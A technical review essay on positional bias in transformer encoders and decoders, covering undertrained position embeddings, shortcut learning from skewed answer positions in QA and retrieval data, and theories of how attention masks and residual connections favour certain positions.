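Longformer's position embeddings start as repeated copies of the same 512 vectors, so positions 3, 515 and 1,027 have identical vectors when training begins. Most tokens attend only to the 256 tokens on either side, so their attention never covers two copies at once. For classification, however, [CLS] attends to the whole document, and its attention can't distinguish these positions by their vectors. If later training leaves the copies similar, any bias in [CLS]'s attention towards certain positions should recur every 512 tokens instead of fading towards the end.

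### Accuracy by position in TriviaQA

Tao and colleagues tested the undertraining explanation on extractive question answering, in which a model reads a question and a passage and marks where the answer starts and ends. The model learns one vector S and uses it to score the final vector Tᵢ of every token in the passage:

P(start = s) = exp(S·Tₛ) / Σᵢ exp(S·Tᵢ)

S is the same for every position, so it can identify an answer at position 400 only if the final vectors there resemble those at the positions where S was trained to identify answers.

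They fine-tuned BERT on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with documents that contain the answers. They cut the documents to 800 words, which is still too long for BERT, so they split each one into several inputs, the last of which was usually short. Training updated the vector for position 0 in every step and the vector for position 511 in 62.58% of steps. They grouped the test questions by where BERT placed the start of its answer. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

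| Start of the model's answer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Positions 0–127 | 65.36 |
| Positions 128–255 | 58.45 |
| Positions 256–383 | 57.42 |
| Positions 384–511 | 57.03 |

F1 falls by 8.33 points from the first quarter to the last, in the direction that undertraining predicts, but 6.91 of those points are lost between the first quarter and the second. The number of updates to each position's embedding should fall more gradually than that, unless the short inputs all have about the same length. Embeddings in the last two quarters get the fewest updates, yet F1 hardly changes there.

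The last vector also received many updates, despite the figure of 62.58%. Four passes through some 110,000 questions, in batches of 16, gave it at least 17,000 updates, whether the figure is a share of steps or of inputs. A share of inputs is more plausible, and would mean that nearly every step updated the vector. If the figure were a share of steps, only about 6% of inputs could have filled the window, because 1 − 0.94¹⁶ is about 0.63. That is hard to reconcile with documents that average nearly 750 words, most of which should fill at least one window.

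The questions in the four groups may not be equally hard. An answer in TriviaQA often appears several times in its document, and any mention counts as correct. A question whose answer appears ten times probably has an early mention and gives the model ten chances. A model is more likely to answer from late in the document when there is no obvious early mention. The questions are grouped by the position of the model's own answer, so the last group also includes its wrong guesses at late positions, even when the right answer was near the top. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not strictly fair.

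BERT might instead have copied its preference from training answers that mostly come early. To guard against this, when an answer appeared several times in a training document, they picked one mention at random as the label, which spread the labels almost evenly over the documents. Late positions still got fewer labels than early ones, because fewer inputs were long enough to reach them.

### Random Padding

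Their remedy, Random Padding, changes only fine-tuning. It moves a random number of padding tokens from the end of the input to the gap between [CLS] and the question. This pushes the question and the passage to later positions, a phase shift whose size varies randomly from text to text. [CLS] stays at position 0 because some question-answering models use its score to signal that a passage contains no answer. At test time, the padding stays at the end.

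Tao and colleagues compared models with and without Random Padding, using five runs of each. The table gives the change in F1 on the test set.

| Training passages | Test passages | BERT | ELECTRA | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 100–800 words | +1.07 | +1.45 | +1.37 |
| 250 words | 100–800 words | +1.06 | +0.80 | +0.46 |
| 400 words | 100–800 words | +0.42 | −0.13 | +0.44 |
| 100–800 words | 100–800 words | +0.73 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
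| 800 words | 800 words | +0.38 | +0.22 | +0.26 |

The gains are largest when training passages are short and test passages are longer, which is what we would expect if Random Padding makes up for missing updates. They shrink when the lengths match. On three other question-answering datasets, BERT gained between 0.29 and 0.82 points.

The differences between models are harder to explain by pre-training. When training and test lengths match, BERT gains most, and Tao and colleagues suggest that its 128-token pre-training left more room for improvement. But after training on 100-word passages, RoBERTa and ELECTRA gain more than BERT, although their late vectors had full-length pre-training. Well-trained late vectors are evidently not enough if fine-tuning never uses them. Fine-tuning leaves those vectors unchanged while adapting the rest of the network to early positions, so the network may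 no longer work well with them.

Random Padding is supposed to give every position vector an almost equal chance of an update. It doesn't. Ignoring the fixed [CLS], a text of m tokens can start at 513 − m different places in a 512-token window, and the share of these placements that cover position j is

min(j + 1, 512 − j, m, 513 − m) / (513 − m)

For a 128-token text there are 385 placements. A position in the middle of the window is covered by 128 of them, or 33%, while position 500 is covered by 12, or 3%. Only one placement reaches the last position, and only one reaches the first. With the mixture of text lengths from the earlier example, the shares of texts that update each position are:

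| Position | Ordinary padding | Random Padding |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 33% |
| 200 | 50% | 60% |
| 400 | 20% | 48% |
| 500 | 20% | 23% |

Random Padding mostly helps the middle of the window. It does little for the last few positions, and it takes most of the updates away from the first ones, where every text starts at test time. This may slightly hurt performance on early answers. For BERT trained on 100-word passages, F1 fell by 0.78 on questions with an answer in the first 100 tokens, though scores varied by about that much between runs. F1 rose at every training-set size Tao and colleagues tried, including by one to two points with only 5% of the questions, although they had worried that losing early updates would do more harm with little training data.

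The questions with no answer in the first 100 tokens show how much of the problem Random Padding solves. These are BERT's F1 scores after training on 100-word passages:

| | Answer in first 100 tokens | All answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary padding | 71.92 | 39.67 |
| Random Padding | 71.14 | 43.43 |

The gain of 3.76 points on late answers is much larger than the average gain, which supports the view that the method improves late positions in particular. But the gap between the two groups shrinks by only about a seventh, from 32.3 to 27.7 points. Some of the remaining gap is unrelated to position, because answers with many mentions are easier to find and usually have an early mention.

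On the same group of late answers, training on longer passages helped about three times as much as Random Padding. BERT scored 51.51 after training on 400-word passages with ordinary padding, 11.84 points above the version trained on 100-word passages. Longer passages also update late vectors, but they teach the model to pick an answer out of more text too. Much of the loss on late answers therefore seems to come from a lack of training on long texts, which moving short texts to different positions can't fix.

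Even the 3.76-point gain isn't clearly due to better-trained vectors. Random Padding moves the labelled answer along with the passage, so late positions get answers as well as updates. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether those positions had been getting too few updates or too few labelled answers.

Random Padding had almost no effect on NewsQA, a set of questions about long news articles (F1 was 70.96 without it and 70.93 with it). Tao and colleagues conclude that position vectors are properly trained when most inputs fill the window. But full inputs contain no padding to move, so Random Padding leaves them unchanged, and the result would be the same whether late positions worked well or badly. Accuracy by answer position would be more informative, because if undertraining is the cause, a model trained on full inputs should do no worse at late positions.

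### Positions with no training at all

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, studied the extreme case, in which training never updates the late position vectors. They trained small decoders from scratch to copy the token K places before the last one. For the sequence 7, 3, 9, 4 and K = 1, the correct output is 9. The training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, and the test sequences had up to 48.

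With K = 1, a one-layer model with learned absolute vectors was always right at the training lengths, but its accuracy dropped to about 0.07 on longer sequences, where guessing would give 0.05. The same model with rotary encoding still scored 0.83 at length 48.

Singh and colleagues attribute the failure to position vectors that receive zero gradient. If no training sequence has more than 16 tokens, the vectors from position 16 onwards never affect the loss, so they keep their random starting values or shrink towards zero under weight decay. Either way, they contain no information about the task. In a sequence of 48 tokens, the last token and the token to copy both have such vectors, so nothing the model has learned about position can connect them. Attention instead goes to some fixed place within the first 16 positions, which Singh and colleagues call position pinning, and the model finds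 the right token only by chance.

Accuracy stayed near chance regardless of the size of the untrained vectors. They were about as long as the trained ones without weight decay, and weight decay shrank them to a small fraction of that length. Stretching the trained part of the table over the longer sequence didn't help either, because it changes the spacing between positions and the task depends on an exact distance.

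Rotary encoding avoids the problem because it has no table, and position affects its attention scores only through distance. A head that has learned to look two places back at length 16 also looks two places back at length 48. Its attention does become more diluted, because softmax divides it among more tokens. If r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target's, the target's share in a sequence of L tokens is

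1 / (1 + (L − 1)r)

With K = 2, this share fell from 0.83 at length 16 to 0.69 at length 48, which was still enough for perfect accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also trained a two-layer decoder to copy the token three places back at every position, which shows where in the sequence the errors occur. The model with rotary encoding scored 1.00 at length 48. The one with learned vectors stayed accurate at the trained positions and fell to chance beyond them, so its overall score followed the share of positions that training had covered:

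| Sequence length | Accuracy with learned vectors | Share of positions trained |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

This confirms that position vectors can cause severe position bias if they get no training at all. BERT's case is milder because all 512 of its vectors got some pre-training. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100-word passages, most late vectors got no gradient, as in the small decoders, yet BERT still reached an F1 of 39.67 on late answers, far higher than picking words at random from a long passage would score.

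Other experiments with decoders suggest that the missing updates hurt performance, rather than absolute positions or input length. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained models with learned absolute position vectors on sequences of up to 50 tokens, but gave each sequence a random starting position so that later vectors also got updates. The models then worked on sequences of up to 150 tokens for some tasks, such as copying a string without repeated symbols, but not for others, such as copying strings with repeats.

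In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) report a similar result for a decoder that learns a regression task from examples in its input. The model was trained on inputs with at most 44 examples, and its performance dropped sharply on inputs with more. Using random starting positions during training improved performance significantly, even on inputs longer than any in training.

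Rotary encoding also does not always work better at new lengths. In *SeqPE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models with the GPT-2 architecture on 512-token passages of Wikipedia and tested them on longer ones. They extended the table of learned vectors by interpolation, the remedy that failed on the copying task.

| Input length | Perplexity, learned vectors | Perplexity, rotary |
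|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 20.30 | 19.44 |
| About 1,000 | 21.36 | 35.25 |
| About 2,000 | 37.70 | 113.17 |

The rotary model was slightly better at the training length and much worse beyond it. Interpolation places every new vector between two trained ones, and predicting ordinary text rarely depends on exact distances. Like Longformer's copied table, this suggests that a position can work without being trained itself if its vector is close to trained ones.

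### Biases that undertraining cannot produce

Some encoders favour the beginning of a document even though they have no position vectors that could be poorly trained. For example, the rotary and T5 models in *Dwell in the Beginning* developed this bias only when they were trained to produce document embeddings.

Undertraining also can't explain a preference for late content. Yu and colleagues produced this preference in BERT by fine-tuning it on documents where the evidence came late. If BERT's vectors for late positions were a serious handicap after pre-training, fine-tuning was enough to overcome that handicap.

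## The case that the bias is learned from where evidence sits in the training data

According to the data view, any model that can distinguish positions will use position if position predicts the answer in training, regardless of the model's position encoding. The opposite biases that Yu and colleagues produced in BERT would then be examples of this general rule.

### Position as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing once location no longer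 went with shape. Classifying by location and classifying by shape both fit the training images perfectly, so nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended rule.

Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. A positional shortcut therefore needs both a correlation in the data and a model that can detect position.

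When several features predict the label, a network can rely on one that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label more reliably. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found this by varying both properties. Position should be very easy for BERT to extract, since every input vector contains it.

### How early evidence lowers a contrastive loss

Dense retrievers usually learn from a contrastive loss. Each training example has a query, one document that answers it and m documents that don't. If s⁺ is the query's similarity to the right document and sᵢ⁻ its similarity to the i-th wrong one, the loss is

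L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls as the right document becomes more similar to the query than the wrong ones are.

Suppose each document has two halves with vectors u and v, and the encoder represents the document as a·u + (1 − a)·v, where a is the weight of the opening half. Suppose also that the query's dot product is 1 with the half that answers it and 0 with any other text. If the answer is always in the opening half, then s⁺ = a, every sᵢ⁻ is 0, and the loss becomes

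L(a) = log(1 + m·exp(−a/τ))

This falls steadily as a rises, so training pushes all the weight onto the opening. If the answer is in each half equally often, the average loss is ½L(a) + ½L(1 − a). Because L is convex, this average is lowest at a = ½. With nine wrong documents and τ = 0.25, the losses are:

| Weight on the opening | Answer always in the opening | Answer in either half equally often |
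|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.23 |

Position alone doesn't separate right documents from wrong ones, because every document has an opening. When the answer is in the opening, a vector dominated by the opening matches the query better, which lowers the loss. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that a mechanism of this kind explains their results, but they don't formally analyze training.

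A low loss doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the whole document either. Robinson, Sun and colleagues proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) that an encoder can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss while ignoring any one feature of its input. The proof assumes independent, evenly distributed features and an unlimited number of wrong examples. In their experiments with images, encoders with a lower loss represented colour better but shape and texture worse. By analogy, if openings are enough to tell documents apart, a retriever can reach a low training loss with vectors that contain little about the endings.

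### Training on first-sentence answers

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested whether the bias is learned from the training data using SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Of its 87,599 training questions, 28,263 have their answer in the first sentence of the paragraph. The researchers trained three models on only those questions and tested them on the full development set, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence. For comparison, they trained the same models on a random sample of equal size.

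| Training questions | BERT | XLNet | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 85.06 | 88.32 | 70.52 |
| First-sentence answers only | 37.48 | 45.27 | 27.92 |
| The same, paragraphs cut to the first sentence | 81.18 | 82.84 | 63.21 |
| The same, sentences shuffled | 81.90 | 86.18 | 65.20 |

BERT's overall F1 score of 37.48 combines 85.81 on questions with an answer in the first sentence and 12.12 on all the others. The model had learned to answer questions well only when the answer was in the first sentence.

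XLNet, a transformer with relative position encoding, lost almost as much as BERT, though Ko and colleagues credit the encoding with reducing the bias somewhat. Their separate scores for XLNet, 87.24 for first-sentence answers and 16.77 for the others, would average about 41, not the reported 45.27. At least one of these figures must be wrong, but the error is too small to affect the conclusion.

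BiDAF has no position embeddings, but it can still tell early words from late ones because it is a recurrent network, which processes words in order and carries a summary forward. It scored 72.91 on answers in the first sentence and 4.34 on the rest, so learned position vectors are evidently not necessary for a severe position bias.

The last two rows of the table use the same questions as the second row, yet BERT recovers to within four points of the random sample. The type of question therefore can't be the main cause of the second row's lower score, even if questions about first sentences are different, perhaps more often about definitions, and prepare a model badly for the others.

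Shuffling works because it moves the answer's sentence to a random place, so position no longer predicts the answer. But the shuffled paragraph may no longer make sense, which could explain why the scores stay a little below those for the random sample.

The recovery after truncation is more surprising, because every answer is still at the start of the input. The reason probably lies in how these models learn to choose an answer. If zᵢ is BERT's score for token i as the start of the answer, the gradient of the loss for that token is

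∂L/∂zᵢ = P(start = i) − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct starting token and 0 for every other. When training uses whole paragraphs, a token outside the first sentence is never correct. Its gradient is always positive, so every update pushes its score down, and BERT can satisfy all these updates at once by learning to reject late positions. When the paragraphs end after the first sentence, there are no late tokens to push down, and BERT never learns to reject them.

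This result also counts against undertraining as the cause of the bias here. Truncating paragraphs gives the later position vectors fewer updates, so if undertraining were the cause, truncation should have made the bias worse. Instead, F1 rose from 37.48 to 81.18. Neither training set had answers at the late positions, but only the whole paragraphs trained BERT not to predict answers there. SQuAD paragraphs are short, however, and the same might not hold for answers hundreds of tokens further on.

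### Other skews

The bias shifts to later sentences when the training answers are there. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on questions answered in the second sentence, it scored 43.14 on the full development set. The score was 52.89 with answers only in the third sentence, 58.01 with the fourth, and 66.69 with the fifth or later. In each case BERT did best on answers from the sentence position it was trained on. The later groups produce a milder bias even though they contain fewer questions. Sentences vary in length, so the fourth sentence covers a wider range of token positions than the first, and position predicts the answer's location less exactly.

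The effect also depends on the dataset. On NewsQA, training on first-sentence answers gave an F1 of 27.99, while training on an equal number of later answers gave 56.15. On NaturalQuestions, which consists of Google queries and passages that answer them, training on later answers lowered F1 more, to 49.59, compared with 56.79 for first-sentence answers.

Relative encodings supply the distances between words, so they don't prevent position bias when the predictive cue is the answer's distance from another word. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, measured the distance between each SQuAD answer and the nearest word that also occurs in the question. They trained BERT only on questions where that word comes before the answer. Compared with training on all of SQuAD, F1 fell by about 2 points on questions where the shared word was immediately before the answer and by about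 21 points where it was immediately after.

The training task can shape position bias in decoders too. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models from scratch on memory tasks. The models recalled items almost perfectly at every position when the task required the whole list, but recalled the end of the list better when it mostly required recent items. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks did best at the two ends and worst in the middle.

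### Where the bias appears inside BERT

To see how the bias develops across layers, Ko and colleagues compared a BERT model trained on first-sentence answers with one trained on all of SQuAD and one without fine-tuning. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between a token's current vector and its original word vector. They treat this similarity as a measure of how much word information the layer preserves.

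In the last layer, the biased version had higher similarity at the front of the passage than the version trained on all of SQuAD, and its similarity dropped after the first few tokens. The difference between the versions grew from layer to layer. The correlation between each layer's similarities and the scores that BERT finally gave to tokens as possible answers was also much higher in the biased version, especially in the last few layers.

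This pattern fits a bias that fine-tuning builds up through the network's layers, rather than one fully present when BERT adds the position vectors to the word vectors. But cosine similarity is a crude measure, because a layer can lower it by rotating a word's vector without losing any information about the word. The analysis therefore shows that the biased BERT processes early and late tokens differently, but it doesn't prove that late tokens have lost their meaning.

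### How quickly models learn the position shortcut

Question-answering models can learn to rely on position or on other shortcuts. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, selected training questions that a model could answer in any of three ways: by looking in the first sentence, by finding the sentence that shares the longest phrase with the question, or by picking the only name or date of the right type. They then tested BERT and RoBERTa on questions where only one of these shortcuts worked.

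On both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, BERT and RoBERTa scored highest throughout training on questions where only the position shortcut worked. Their scores on those questions rose sharply within the first several hundred steps. However, the models had learned a mixture of shortcuts, since they also scored higher where one of the other shortcuts worked than where none did. RoBERTa scored higher than BERT where no shortcut worked. The two have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their pre-training.

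Shinoda and colleagues also estimated how much information a model needs to learn the answers when only one shortcut is available. On NaturalQuestions, BERT needed 6.28 kilobits with the position shortcut and about 12 with either of the others. The gap was much smaller on SQuAD, where RoBERTa learned phrase matching slightly more easily than position.

### When document embeddings come to favour openings

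*Dwell in the Beginning* followed one retriever, a version of T5 with rotary encoding and a 2,048-token input limit, through each stage of its training. The researchers first trained it to fill in missing words in 8 billion tokens from MS MARCO, a collection of web documents and search queries. They then used contrastive pre-training to teach it to give similar vectors to two random excerpts of the same document. Finally, they fine-tuned it on MS MARCO queries paired with relevant documents.

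The bias toward openings first appeared with contrastive pre-training. After that stage, a document's vector tended to be more similar to the vectors of its earlier segments than to those of its later ones. This was true both when the document vector came from T5's decoder and when it was the average of the token vectors.

Fine-tuning strengthened the bias toward the beginning of the document. For 1,130 queries, the researchers moved the relevant passage to ten evenly spaced places in its document and ran the search again each time. Compared with the unchanged documents, results were better when the passage was at the very beginning and worse when it was anywhere else. More rounds of fine-tuning widened the difference. RepLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter decoder also fine-tuned on MS MARCO, showed the same pattern.

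The position of evidence in the training data explains the effect of fine-tuning well. In 75,000 MS MARCO training documents, half of the relevant passages start within the first 746 characters. At about four characters per token, that is less than a tenth of the model's input window.

The bias from contrastive pre-training is harder to explain this way. The excerpts came from random places, so the pairing did not favour beginnings. The researchers suggest that the bias comes from the text itself, because web documents often follow the "inverted pyramid" of news writing, with the most important facts first. If so, the early sentences of an excerpt would also tend to be more informative about the document than the later ones, and a model would benefit from giving them more weight.

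They didn't test this explanation. One test would be to repeat the contrastive pre-training on documents with their sentences in reverse order. If the writing style causes the bias, the model should favour endings. If it still favours beginnings, the cause is more likely to be in the model.

### Displacing a positional shortcut

When every training answer is in the first sentence, no example contradicts the shortcut of looking only there. Real data usually contain exceptions. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) studied whether exceptions can make a model stop using a shortcut it has already learned. They trained small transformers on sequences of five numbers. The correct label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was to check only the first number. They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right label, then tested each model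 on sequences where the shortcut always gave the wrong one.

A run counted as successful if the model got every test sequence right at some point in training. The table gives the share of successful runs, out of 30, for two-layer models.

| Training examples that fit the shortcut | One attention head | Two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 53% | 67% |
| 90% | 67% | 77% |

Models with a single layer almost never succeeded at 90%. They stayed with the shortcut for the whole of training.

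Chou and Hoang attribute the larger models' success to what they call shortcut saturation. Once a model applies the shortcut with confidence, the examples that fit it have almost no loss left and produce almost no gradient. The model still gets the exceptions wrong, so they produce large gradients. If a model has settled on the shortcut, the total gradients from the two groups must cancel out. With nine fitting examples for every exception, the average exception must then have a gradient about nine times as large as the average fitting example's.

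Chou and Hoang measured these gradients in a companion task, where the shortcut was to check the largest number instead of the first. The ratio was 8.8 in one-layer models with one head, which remained stuck, and 16.8 in two-layer models with two heads. A second layer may let the network learn the correct rule while the first layer still uses the shortcut. In the task with the positional shortcut, the larger models' attention to the first number peaked at 0.67 and had fallen to 0.31 by the time they got every test sequence right. This evidence is correlational, since Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients to see whether the outcome changed.

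The models failed at an even split because the sum rule is hard and they never learned it. The first number didn't predict the label at that split, so they had no shortcut to learn either. The 0% result therefore doesn't measure position bias and isn't evidence against balanced data. Where models can learn to match content without the help of a shortcut, balanced data work well, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments they produced the least position bias.

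These models also had 15,000 passes through their training data to unlearn the shortcut, while Ko and colleagues trained BERT for two. Shortcuts may do lasting harm in more ordinary training runs. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) found that question-answering models learn shortcut questions first, and that a high share of these questions hinders the learning of harder skills later.

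### From artificial to natural skew

The experiments on SQuAD show that BERT can learn a positional shortcut, but they don't show that this explains the bias of models trained on ordinary data, because no ordinary dataset has all its answers in the first sentence. Ko and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. When they trained BERT on all of SQuAD, it scored nearly the same on first-sentence answers (88.68) as on the others (88.61).

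Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share with answers outside the first sentence. When the share was zero, BERT did far better on questions with first-sentence answers than on the rest. The scores for the two groups became equal when the share reached about 70%. The share in SQuAD as a whole is 68%, so if the bias is learned from the data, a model trained on all of SQuAD should show almost none, as Ko and colleagues found. A share of 70% is also close to an even spread, which in a four-sentence paragraph would put 75% of answers outside the first sentence.

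News articles are an example of training data in which the position of evidence is naturally very skewed. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019) describes earlier work in which summarisation models learned to pick early sentences when trained on news articles, but not when trained on texts from other domains. As many as 58% of the selected sentences came from the opening. Shuffling the sentences of the training articles reduced performance considerably, again only for news. Shuffling also destroys coherence, so the paper varied position, coherence and context separately, and attributes most of the drop to the loss of position cues.

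*Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that weakening a summariser's reliance on position significantly raised its scores on XSum, a news collection where the key content is less concentrated at the top.

Retrievers trained on ordinary data are biased as well. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) took 250 questions, each with one sentence that answers it, and moved that sentence through an otherwise unchanged document. Every retriever they tested gave the document a lower score when the sentence was no longer first. The bias was strongest in Dragon-RoBERTa and in a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Yu and colleagues point out that Contriever is less biased without this fine-tuning. They also cite work by Hofstätter and colleagues in which rerankers, models that process a query and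 a document together, inherited a skew toward early positions from their training data.

Comparing Contriever before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO doesn't isolate the effect of where evidence is placed, because fine-tuning changes much more than that. Fayyaz and colleagues measured bias with a t-statistic, which is the average change in score divided by its standard error, so a high value can mean a large effect or merely a consistent one. RetroMAE was also fine-tuned on MS MARCO but had a weaker bias than the fine-tuned Contriever, so the skew of the training data doesn't determine the strength of the bias by itself.

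Contriever was somewhat biased towards the openings of documents even before it was trained on MS MARCO. Until then it had been trained only on excerpts of documents, as T5 was in its second stage of training, with no queries and no labelled evidence that could have been skewed towards the beginning.

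## The case that attention and pooling produce the bias

The architectural view could explain why T5 and Contriever favoured the openings of documents before any training on queries. Attention mixes tokens over many layers, and pooling reduces the result to one vector. These steps may give some positions more influence than others, whatever the training texts contain.

The theory behind this view is about decoders, whose causal mask treats early and late tokens differently. Encoders have no such mask, so only part of the theory can apply to them.

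### How a causal mask favours the first token

Suppose a text has four tokens, and each token attends equally to every token it can. Under a causal mask, token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 attends equally to tokens 1 and 2, and so on. After one layer, the vector of token 4 is an even mixture of all four tokens.

The second layer mixes vectors that are already mixtures. Token 4 again averages four vectors, but token 1 makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its accumulated weight is therefore

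(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 0.52

Token 4 contributes only to its own vector, so its weight is (1/4)/4, or about 0.06. In a bidirectional encoder with uniform attention, every token averages all four vectors in every layer, so the weights stay equal.

| Weight in the last token's vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, one layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
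| Causal mask, two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Causal mask, three layers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| No mask, any number of layers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a general formula for long texts. If x is a token's place as a fraction of the text's length, its influence on the last token after H layers of uniform causal attention is proportional to

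(ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

With two layers, a token 10% of the way through the text has about 22 times as much influence as a token 90% of the way through.

Attention in trained models is far from uniform, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the first token wins anyway if the network is deep enough. Softmax never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero. As long as the model's matrices stay bounded, there is some ε > 0 such that every permitted token gets at least ε of the attention in every layer. The first token attends only to itself, so weight that reaches it never leaves, while every other token passes at least ε of its weight to the first token in each layer. For any token j after the first, the accumulated weight after t layers is at most

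C · (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C is a constant below 1. This bound shrinks to zero as layers are added, and it shrinks faster for later tokens. The result holds for any text and any learned weights that meet the conditions.

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the item in a list that matched a query and return its label. They placed the matching item at random, so position didn't predict the answer. The networks still did better on early items, and the advantage grew with more layers.

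### Why real decoders also favour recent tokens

The theorem leaves out residual connections. In a real transformer, each layer adds its attention output to a token's existing vector, so the token keeps part of its old content. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include this by replacing the attention matrix A of each layer with

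R = (1 − λ)I + λA

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it is, and λ is the share of the new vector that comes from attention. With λ = ½ in the four-token example, the last token's weights on the four tokens after two layers are 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, so the first and last tokens now count most and the middle ones least.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that three factors shape this profile. The causal mask moves influence towards the beginning, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens, such as ALiBi, move it towards the end. In the limit of infinite depth, all influence still ends up on the first token if the sum of λ over the layers is infinite, as it is when λ is the same in every layer. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence.

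They tested the theory in 30 settings, pairing each of ten decoders of 28 to 80 layers with three text collections. For each setting, they predicted how much each input token influences the model's next word and compared this with the measured effect of small changes to each token's input vector. Their error measure is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 for a version with λ fixed at ½, and 0.09 with λ measured separately in each layer. For the ALiBi models, they computed the attention in these predictions from only the mask and the distance penalties, without using the content of the texts.

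But the values of λ came from trained models. Chowdhury objects that this makes the argument partly circular, because training may have produced the property that the theory uses to explain the bias. He therefore measured influence in a 24-layer Qwen2 decoder with random weights. The untrained model already had the U-shaped profile, which was nearly identical with and without rotary encoding. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards.

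This is good evidence that decoders start with a position bias, but it concerns influence on the next word. Neither theory shows how much accuracy a model loses when the evidence it needs is in the middle of the input.

### How rotary decoders recover absolute position

Rotary encoding gives attention only the distance between two tokens, yet decoders that use it can tell position 3 from position 100. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) identifies two sources of this information about absolute position.

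One is the causal mask. If the attention score depends only on distance, as f(i − j), softmax turns it into the weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(f(i − j)) / Zᵢ, with Zᵢ = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))

The number of terms in Zᵢ grows with i. If all scores are equal, the token at position 3 gives each of four tokens a weight of 1/4, while the token at position 99 gives each of 100 tokens a weight of 1/100. Later layers can use this difference.

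The other source is the token at position 0. It attends only to itself, so if every input begins with the same special token, its vector at each layer is the same in every text. Later tokens that attend to it receive a fixed signal from the start of the text.

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much better they could predict attention scores from distance and absolute position together than from distance alone. In the three decoders they compared, absolute position explained only 1.4% to 1.8% of the variation, averaged over all attention heads. The figure was 25% to 31% for the first five positions and about 0.3% beyond position 200, so absolute position helps predict attention scores mainly near the start of a text.

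Removing the causal mask without retraining the models left between 9% and 35% of the effect. This leaves open whether the same two sources exist in models trained without a mask.

In an encoder, Zᵢ always has one term for every token in the text, but its value can still depend on position. Suppose scores are high only for a token and its immediate neighbours. Zᵢ then has three large terms for a token in the middle and two for a token at either edge. With relative or rotary encoding, Zᵢ can therefore distinguish edge tokens from middle ones even without special tokens. This can produce position bias, but it doesn't favour the beginning over the end when attention falls off equally in both directions, because the two edges then have the same effect on Zᵢ.

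### What carries over to encoders

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* identifies two sources of position bias, the causal mask and the position encoding. An encoder with full attention has only the position encoding.

Wu and colleagues considered a mask under which the first K tokens all attend to one another and every later token attends to them. With enough layers, all influence ends up on those K tokens, and each keeps a share above some positive minimum. If K is the length of the whole text, this describes an encoder, so no single token ends up with all the influence. The shares can still be unequal, because the minimum may be very small.

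In an encoder, residual connections make each token keep more of its own content wherever it is, so they don't favour the end of a text either. With four tokens, uniform attention and λ = ½, each token's vector after two layers has a weight of 0.44 on that token and about 0.19 on each of the others. Averaging the four vectors gives every token a weight of 0.25 again.

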